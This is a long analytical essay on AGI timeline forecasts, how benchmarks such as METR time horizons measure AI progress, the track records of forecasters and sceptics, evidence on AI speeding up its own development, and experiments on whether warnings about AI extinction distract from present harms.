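*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the scenario that drew the most attention, describes AI that automates coding, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence within 2027. It opens with an unconditional prediction that superhuman AI will have an enormous impact "over the next decade". In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to prevent misunderstandings, saying "we don't know exactly when AGI will be built" and explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because a long tail of late dates pulls the median past the most likely year.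 Co-author Eli Lifland said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. They express doubt in the note only about when AGI will arrive, as OpenAI does in its charter's sentence on timelines.

Their current model appears in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August. It forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simplest version uses "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up those engineers:

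1. Kokotajlo's median estimate of uplift is 2, so the gain above no speed-up (uplift minus 1) is 1.
2. He estimates that this gain doubles every 5 months.
3. An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, which is a gain of 19.
4. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to spring 2028.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value for present uplift. The figure comes from a METR study whose result METR itself thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.04 adds almost two years to the forecast, but no starting value makes the forecast "never". The calculation assumes continued doubling, and a quantity that keeps doubling eventually passes any threshold.

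The full model contains the same assumption in a less obvious place. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the forecasters set its ceiling above 100% so that the curve crosses 100% at some finite level of ability. They write that with a ceiling of exactly 100%, people would always remain better at some important tasks, "which we think is unrealistic". A sceptic could insert q here by giving some probability to a ceiling of 100% or lower. The forecasters rule this out by judgement, which is plausible for coding but much less secure for everything else that people do.

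The update also estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive in two other ways, from the length of tasks AI agents can complete and from AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer. Their agreement is some evidence about the date, though the forecasters admit they may have chosen parameters with their existing views in mind. But it isn't evidence that AGI is achievable, because each method extends a trend to a threshold the forecasters assume it will reach.

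The forecasters add back some doubt when they adjust the model's results by hand. Brendan Halstead's result from the model was a nearly 90% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, partly because of "unknown unknowns", and cut it to 80%. Lifland moved his dates later for a similar reason. Neither says how much of the remaining probability he assigns to "never".

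All these figures now also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it. The forecasters had not been clear about this before August, and some had explicitly made that assumption while their supplementary materials implied the opposite. A reader who thinks governments may halt AI has to lower the figures again.

Their dates have moved in both directions. Sarma and colleagues note that by the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's estimate for AGI had slipped from about 2027 to about 2030. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised their 65% figure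 to about 75%, and the dates published in August were slightly earlier again.

The group shortened its timelines again in late 2026, after a new METR report. In a newsletter post responding to the change, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with its direction but put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the group's estimate. In the same post, thezvi warned against any plan that fails if the decisive events do not come in 2027. Both thezvi and the group expect such AI soon. Sceptics who doubt that it will come at all would have to dispute the S-shaped curve's ceiling, or the step from coding to everything else.

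### A map of opinion without a place for "never"

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues sorts expert opinion into three archetypes. Scaling maximalists expect present methods, with more computing power, to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s, and *AI 2027* is the review's most detailed example. Paradigm shift advocates think deep learning is a sound foundation but needs new ideas. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun, for instance, argues that language models lack a model of the world and the capacity to plan. The optimists in this group expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s, and its more sceptical members, among whom the review places Gary Marcus, expect it in the 2050s or later. Economic sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, mainly doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly.

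Every archetype has AGI arriving or leaves its arrival open. The map has no place for Landgrebe and Smith, who think computers can never have the brain's abilities, or for van Rooij and colleagues. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree "not just on timing but also on feasibility", but their analysis narrows this to whether scaling up present methods will be enough, which they call arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting. They also consider a strong version of this doubt, that present systems may be unable to invent the better designs that would succeed them, but people could still invent those designs.

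The review's closest scenario to AGI never arriving is stagnation. Sarma and colleagues list possible causes, including a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, public backlash and regulation. They acknowledge that they assume investment and progress will continue and leave the scenario undeveloped. The review therefore gives governments advice for early and late AGI but almost none for a long stall.

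Their list of gaps in method is more useful to sceptics:

- Nobody can score forecasts of AGI, because it has not arrived.
- Single teams build the influential models, and few outsiders have tried to reproduce or attack them.
- Tests of AI wear out quickly, so it is hard to say what a rising score means.
- AI researchers know the technology, expert forecasters know forecasting, and no evidence shows whose estimates deserve more weight.
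- Forecasts attract money and talent, and so help to bring about what they predict.

Sarma and colleagues therefore rate the general shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal and any particular date as a weak one. The first gap is worse for q than for G. A forecast of AGI by 2030 can be checked in 2030, but events can only refute a forecast of "never", not confirm it. Evidence about q has to come from other sources, such as proofs about learning or signs that progress has stopped.

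### From models to headlines

Claim B, that people who discuss dates skip feasibility, is false of Cotra, who assigned feasibility a probability, and of Davidson, who tried a version of his model that included one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders combined the chance that AGI is infeasible with the chances that it arrives late or costs too much. The claim is largely true of the *AI 2027* forecasters, who assume AGI will arrive and argue about how fast. They state most of their assumptions openly, but the one about the curve's ceiling appears only deep in the model.

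Summaries mostly omit even Cotra's doubt. A careful review by Sarma and colleagues gives her median as "around 2050" but leaves out the 10% probability she puts on no anchor sufficing. That omission does limited harm, because her median already allows for the 10%. Leaving q out matters more when the quoted date comes from a conditional forecast, as the AI Futures Project's dates do.

Newspapers then simplify the forecasts further. In January 2026, AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* complained of "substantial errors" in articles about the group's revised dates, including a Guardian article headlined "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* printed Kokotajlo's reminder that 2027 had never been a certainty, but then replaced that year with two new dates,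 the early 2030s for AI that does its own research and about 2034 for superintelligence.

A delay of this kind could mean that the forecaster thinks AGI is harder than expected, or that it may not come, and readers who see only the new date cannot tell which. If a forecaster held the worked example's G with q at 0.3, and a newspaper printed only the median of G, its readers would see 2035, but the forecaster's own median would be 2046.

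## What AI systems have done, and how forecasters and sceptics have fared

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, extends measured trends until they reach a threshold. The reliability of its forecast depends on what the trends measure and on how earlier forecasts turned out. Sceptics can also be judged on their record, since several of them named things that AI could not do.

### Measuring AI by the length of tasks

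The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR, which grades tasks by how long they take a skilled person. One task is to write software that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, without recording any payment twice. Human experts needed an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes, according to Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

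1. Skilled professionals attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length.
4. The length at which that chance is 50% is the agent's "time horizon".

The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can run, and agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people as new to the project as a freelancer on the first day, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an experienced employee's work.

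Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That is a 180-fold rise, or one doubling about every 4.7 months. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that the horizon has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 but every three to four months since 2024, citing METR's update of 20 November for the faster rate.

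The choice between those rates shifts the forecast by about two years. Getting from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, takes 7.4 doublings. Starting from February 2026, an agent would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2030 at seven months per doubling, or in spring 2028 at three and a half.

METR's time horizon estimates for the strongest models are rough. Lee notes that its range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR few that could show its limit. By May 2026, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of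 2.3. At the recent pace, an error of that size would shift a forecast by about four months.

Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equally difficult. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Some of the progress before 2025 was less impressive than it looked, and the progress since then is more impressive by comparison.

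### From test tasks to real work

A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task, none involves working with other agents, and few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside AI companies to measure the length of real research tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. It is about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusts the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations on METR's scale give lengths 41 times greater for Google and 33 times greater for OpenAI.

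A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If performance on real work improved as fast as test scores, it would lag them by about 20 months at four months per doubling, and the gap would only delay the forecasts. Naam's more serious finding is that performance on real work is improving more slowly. From June to October, OpenAI's figure grew far less than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied.

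AI looks more capable when judged by a lower standard of reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Failing about half of all half-day assignments would be unacceptable in an employee, but agents are cheap enough that a researcher can often discard the failures and keep the rest.

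METR tried to capture more of this messiness in its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by including much longer and more open-ended tasks. One task was to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

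Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on answers because a computer can check them.

### Famous theorems and easy questions

AI has advanced far in mathematics, where answers can be checked. FrontierMath is a set of problems that take experts hours or days to solve. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (October 2025), reported that the best score had risen from about 10% to 25% that year. By September 2026 it had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026).

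In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, with Claude. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that they wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that Anthropic later used Claude to cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Williams notes that AI had already produced a computer-checked solution to another Millennium Prize problem by September.

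These results matter for whether AGI is possible. The models could not have copied the proofs from existing text, so the results rule out the view that language models can only rearrange what people have already written. They provide much less evidence about work in which nobody can check an answer quickly.

The same models still get some questions wrong that most people find easy. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they required a model to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the question, the average fell to 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

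The lower figure may not reveal a separate weakness. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each of five attempts would get all five right 86% of the time. But small error rates matter more in long jobs. If an agent made an uncorrected mistake in 3% of steps, it would finish a 100-step job without any uncorrected mistakes only about 5% of the time. Agents do complete long jobs, so they must be catching many of their mistakes. Mistakes are easier to catch in code and proofs than in a photograph.

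All these results are most relevant to whether present methods can produce AGI. Progress on tasks whose results can be checked makes that considerably more likely, but the systems' weak judgement and perception mean that these methods may reach a limit before then.

### The record of people who expected AGI soon

Forecasters have been badly wrong before. In 1958 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI, and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. The 1958 predictions came true, but decades late. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and after the Riemann proof nobody can dispute that a computer has proved an important new theorem.

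In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a pattern in such errors. They collected 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 and found that they most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and then-current predictions resembled those that had already failed. Sceptics often cite the finding to suggest that forecasters always put AGI 20 years away.

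But 95 predictions over six decades are few, and they came from people who chose to publish a date. Someone who expected AI in 300 years had little reason to publish one. The pattern of predicted dates staying the same distance away has also broken since 2012. On Metaculus, the median date was about 50 years away in 2020 and about seven years away in early 2026. Sarma and colleagues add that the AI Impacts estimate for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 in one year. The new dates may also be wrong, but the earliest can be checked within a few years.

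Kokotajlo has a much better record than Simon. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he wrote the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Williams thinks has held up surprisingly well. The *AI 2027* website credits it with foreseeing models that reason step by step, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. However, Kokotajlo's own group compiled that list of successes, and readers are more likely to remember a 2021 scenario that did well than one that did not.

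### The record of people who expected less

In 2022, a group of superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%. AI reached it in July 2025. Even for a well-calibrated forecaster, about one in 43 events given that probability should occur, so a single miss proves little. Todd's October 2026 review covers many more forecasts, made over 18 months, and finds that almost everyone underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts did so by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

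| Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965: machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Not yet, in 2026 | Too early by more than 40 years |
| Superforecasters, 2022: 2.3% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | Gold in July 2025 | Far too low |
| Expert panel: 60% chance that AI solves or helps solve a Millennium problem by 2040 | Two by November 2026 | Too slow |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count | Too slow |
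| Todd: best FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Far too low |
| *AI 2027*: progress through mid-2026 | About 75% of the predicted pace | Too fast |

Todd founded 80,000 Hours, an organisation concerned with AI risk, and expected faster AI progress than most, but still underestimated how well AI would do on FrontierMath. People inside the field also guessed too low. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee judged a set of their own forecasts from early 2026 much too conservative about a month after making them.

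These misses are correlated, because a forecaster who underestimated how well AI would learn from checkable answers would have been wrong about the Olympiad, FrontierMath and coding. The record is therefore better evidence of a single mistake than of a general bias. It also covers forecasts made a year or two ahead, not forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

Sceptics who said AI could not do particular things have fared worse than those who gave low probabilities. Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the New York Times in March 2023 that systems like ChatGPT might well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk. Current models explain the sentence correctly. Landgrebe and Smith expected that machines would never master conversation. Marcus wrote in a 2022 essay that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but the largest gains came afterwards.

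Marcus has a partial defence, because he also argued in the essay that neural networks would need help from systems that follow explicit rules. The Riemann proof came from a language model working with such a system, the proof checker Lean. That fits his advice better than it fits the idea that scaling alone is enough.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The most important forecasts concern a loop in which AI improves AI. METR staff looked for this loop at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, using internal benchmark scores, data on computing power and about 15 interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

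METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On that estimate, if the company now moves twice as fast, it would have moved about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted.

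Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check but said publishing the causes of the acceleration would help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

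The public evidence for a speed-up is weaker than the headline suggests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, but that other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. Naam suggests that much of the change came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up.

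In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because a speedup for one person is not the same as a speedup for the company. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate real progress.

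Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. However, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind later called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International (November 2026).

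The two companies' findings conflict less than they appear to. The companies used different indexes, and Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Together, the findings suggest that AI now helps its makers, though the effect could be anything from slight to twofold, and that people still make the most important contributions to new models.

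### From automated research to superhuman AI

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue that as AI takes over more research, it adds to the workforce, which then builds better AI and so expands the workforce again. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The loop could slow because new ideas get harder to find, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks are hard to automate, and training runs take months however clever the researchers are. Chan and colleagues focus on the difficulty of finding ideas, which they measure with r, the returns to research effort. Progress speeds up if r is above 1, because each software improvement adds enough research labour to make the next one arrive sooner, and fades if r is below 1.

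Earlier estimates for three branches of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues average the figures behind those estimates and assume that AI does all the research. Software efficiency now doubles about every 4.5 months. In their model, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as today.

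The result is sensitive to r. If r were 0.73, the lowest plausible value for one branch, and the other figures stayed the same, each doubling would take about 21% longer than the last, and nine doublings would take about eight years. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty and add that the historical estimates may be too high because computing power was growing quickly at the same time. They also write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

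### From "no one knows how" to "the probability is tiny"

Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, reply that the expectation of imminent AGI is "baseless". The six philosophers and computer scientists argue that nobody can give a precise roadmap to AGI, because anyone who knew how to build it would already have done so. Companies are counting on AI to find the way, but Hattiangadi and colleagues see no evidence that it is even remotely likely to do so. They conclude that any rational estimate of the probability of an AGI catastrophe should be minuscule, and that the energy used in the race to build AGI is the greater danger.

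They describe their opponents as predicting full automation of AI research by 2028. Chan and colleagues extrapolate METR's trend to suggest that AI will complete projects lasting months by mid-2028, but say only that full automation within a few years "should be taken seriously".

Hattiangadi and colleagues are right that Chan's group has no list of the steps from today's systems to superhuman ones. Superhuman systems might require conceptual breakthroughs that nobody has imagined. But if that makes the claim "highly uncertain", as they also write, it cannot make the probability minuscule, because a minuscule probability would mean near certainty that the claim is false.

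It is also wrong to say that anyone who knew how to build AGI would already have built it. Engineers in 1962 knew broadly how to reach the Moon but still needed seven years to do it. A roadmap isn't necessary either. At the start of 2026 no mathematician could have laid out the steps of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but by November there was a proof. Developers of language models choose data and a training method rather than writing the program that solves a problem, and they often learn what the model can do only by testing it.

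A fairer version of the argument uses base rates. Most problems that nobody knows how to solve stay unsolved for the next few years, so the lack of a roadmap is a good reason to lower the estimated chance of AGI by 2030. How much to lower it depends on other evidence, such as the rate of progress and the money spent.

A sceptic can doubt each step towards an AGI catastrophe without making the overall risk minuscule. Suppose, for illustration, that a sceptic gives a 30% chance that AI will automate its own research by 2030, a 20% chance that AGI follows soon if it does, and a 5% chance that AGI then causes a catastrophe. The product is 0.3%, or one in 333, which is not minuscule for a catastrophe that could kill most people. To reduce it to one in a million without changing the other two figures, the sceptic would have to cut the chance that AGI follows from 20% to less than 0.01%. Not knowing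 how AGI would be built cannot justify that much confidence that nobody will build it.

Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to scepticism, instead distinguishes what people who expect superintelligence soon claim about direction (AI will automate AI research, exceed people and transform society) from what they claim about speed and scale (within a few years, by a huge margin). Williams holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and doubts the timing, but thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that the change will be slower, more uneven and less powerful, and that none of them is decisive. Simon's record fits this distinction well, since Simon's errors were in the dates.

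The division leaves out the possibility that systems keep improving but level off below human ability, so progress in the right direction does not guarantee reaching AGI. Williams also defines responsible scepticism to exclude anyone who thinks human abilities rest on something mysterious that machines could never copy. That definition does not exclude van Rooij and colleagues, who accept that thought is computation but argue that finding the program is infeasible. They dispute the direction, so Williams's claim about the best sceptical arguments depends on Guerzhoy being right that their proof fails.

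## Experiments on whether warnings about future AI draw attention from present harms

Critics could be right that talk of AGI crowds out other concerns, regardless of when or whether AGI arrives. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, accuses technology executives of causing this distraction. She argues that people who accept a choice between AI apocalypse and AI redemption overlook the harms of data centres and AI used in war while the executives grow rich.

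In 2023 Blake Richards and three co-authors argued in the magazine Noema that warnings about future AI could distract from present harms because people and institutions have limited attention, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it. But such warnings could also increase concern about present harms. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may become more suspicious of AI in general, including the program that screened their job application.

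Recent history cannot easily show whether warnings about future AI draw attention from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT may have caused both the rush of investment in AI and the fear of extinction, in which case the fear need not have caused the investment. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads the warning.

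### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

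In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat to humanity. A second group read five about AI's present dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in subject but not in tone.

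Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome "or be capable of causing" it, which mixes two questions. The second experiment therefore had separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. The third included all of these questions.

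The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as evidence of an effect.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
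| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

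The headlines made catastrophe seem slightly more plausible. The rise of 0.28 points is equivalent to 28 in every 100 readers moving up one point and the rest not changing their answers.

The only result that favours the distraction claim comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. The adjusted p-value was just above the conventional threshold for significance. The third experiment did not repeat the fall, and it deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement, whereas earlier participants rated only one of each kind. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. But it included no Britons, who made up half of the second sample, so it cannot show whether they react differently.

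Participants rated the impact of an AI catastrophe about the same as that of present harms, which is strange if they were comparing how many people would suffer. Many may have been rating how serious each problem felt, which is another weakness of the impact question.

In the first experiment, readers of extinction headlines also found present harms more plausible, which suggests the opposite of distraction. In the third, the effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant. The data therefore give little support to the idea that talk of extinction helps people who campaign on present harms.

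Hoes and Gilardi conclude that extinction warnings do not distract people from present harms, which participants in every group rated as more likely than catastrophe. Gilardi adds in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate should not be "either-or".

### What five headlines can and cannot show

The experiments measured people's views right after a few minutes of reading, so they could not show the effects of years of such reading. They also could not detect the process that Richards and co-authors described, in which people notice what everyone else is discussing and follow along. By 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of news about extinction, so the experiments compared people who had just read five more headlines with people who had not.

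Rating scales also let people avoid the trade-off central to the critique. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee with limited time has to choose between them. The first two experiments did include rankings, which force a choice, but Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the ratings.

None of the participants answered as a legislator, an editor or the manager of a research budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, takes the result as evidence against a simple version of the claim that such warnings distract individuals, but leaves open whether talk of extinction affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms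 less visible.

Narayanan, who had once made the distraction argument, publicly withdrew it when Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, though he said he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. The paper studied the effect on individual opinion, which he distinguished from the effect on groups that lobby governments. He thought the worry about those groups had not come true either, because campaigners on safety and on ethics had benefited from each other's work. He said there had been many examples of this since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

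Hoes and Gilardi did not test the full critique of AGI timelines. Their experiments used headlines about AI catastrophe and did not vary when AGI would arrive or whether anyone could build it. The results in the table are therefore compatible with the claim that predicted dates lead people to assume AGI is feasible.

### Longer exposure and forced choices

More intensive exposure to warnings about AI has a larger effect on beliefs about extinction. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk and debate at Harvard in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Afterwards, the median attendee put the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development at 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none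 lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

The attendees chose to come, there was no control group, and an author of the book helped run the survey. The questions covered the size of the risk, people's confidence in their estimates and whether reducing the risk should be a global priority, so the results cannot show whether concern about present harms fell. They do show that one evening can change newcomers' views a lot, so repeated exposure may have larger effects than the small ones five headlines had.

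In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues showed 1,063 Americans 15 sets of four messages about AI, drawn from a pool of 18, and asked which message in each set was the most compelling and which the least (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). Of the six themes, jobs did best, followed by children, and extinction did worst. Extinction ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24, and last or second to last in most other groups.

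Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners who take extinction seriously but want to win support by talking about jobs and children, and the result suits that strategy. Their study measures which message persuades people, not whether one concern displaces another. Still, if people choose jobs and children over extinction when they have to pick, warnings about extinction seem unlikely to displace those concerns.

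Public fear of AI has since grown, but it is still not mainly a fear of extinction. In a Chapman University survey from spring 2026, AI entered Americans' ten greatest fears for the first time, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy seventh, while fears of AI replacing people at work and harming relationships were in the top 25. Years of warnings about extinction did not stop people from worrying about nearer problems, but the survey cannot show whether they would have worried more without the warnings.

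### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

In late 2023, someone who works in AI governance took a different approach, examining what had happened to attention to present harms since that spring, when an open letter calling for a pause in AI training and a statement from the Center for AI Safety put extinction in the news. The analysis was posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members regard extinction from AI as a leading problem.

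The analysis drew on new policies, Google searches, the Twitter followers of critics who focus on present harms, grants to their organisations, and a comparison with environmentalism. The policy evidence was mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, but three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit concerned extinction or related dangers.

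For searches, the analyst used data from January 2022 onwards and a statistical model intended to separate interest in extinction from interest in AI generally. Ten of the 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms showed no effect distinguishable from zero. When interest in extinction rose by one standard deviation, searches for the critic Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. The analyst named only copyright as a topic that may have lost attention, but the estimate for AI ethics was also clearly below zero.

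Critics of AI gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the burst of extinction coverage as before it. Their funding did not fall either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without giving a deadline.

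These figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms during 2023, but not a smaller loss. ChatGPT had raised interest in AI generally, so critics could have gained followers and money, but less than they would have without the warnings. The search model accounts for this only if no unmeasured factor affects both kinds of interest, an assumption the analyst admitted was unrealistic. Foundations also take months to decide on grants, so the August 2023 awards may reflect priorities from before the extinction coverage.

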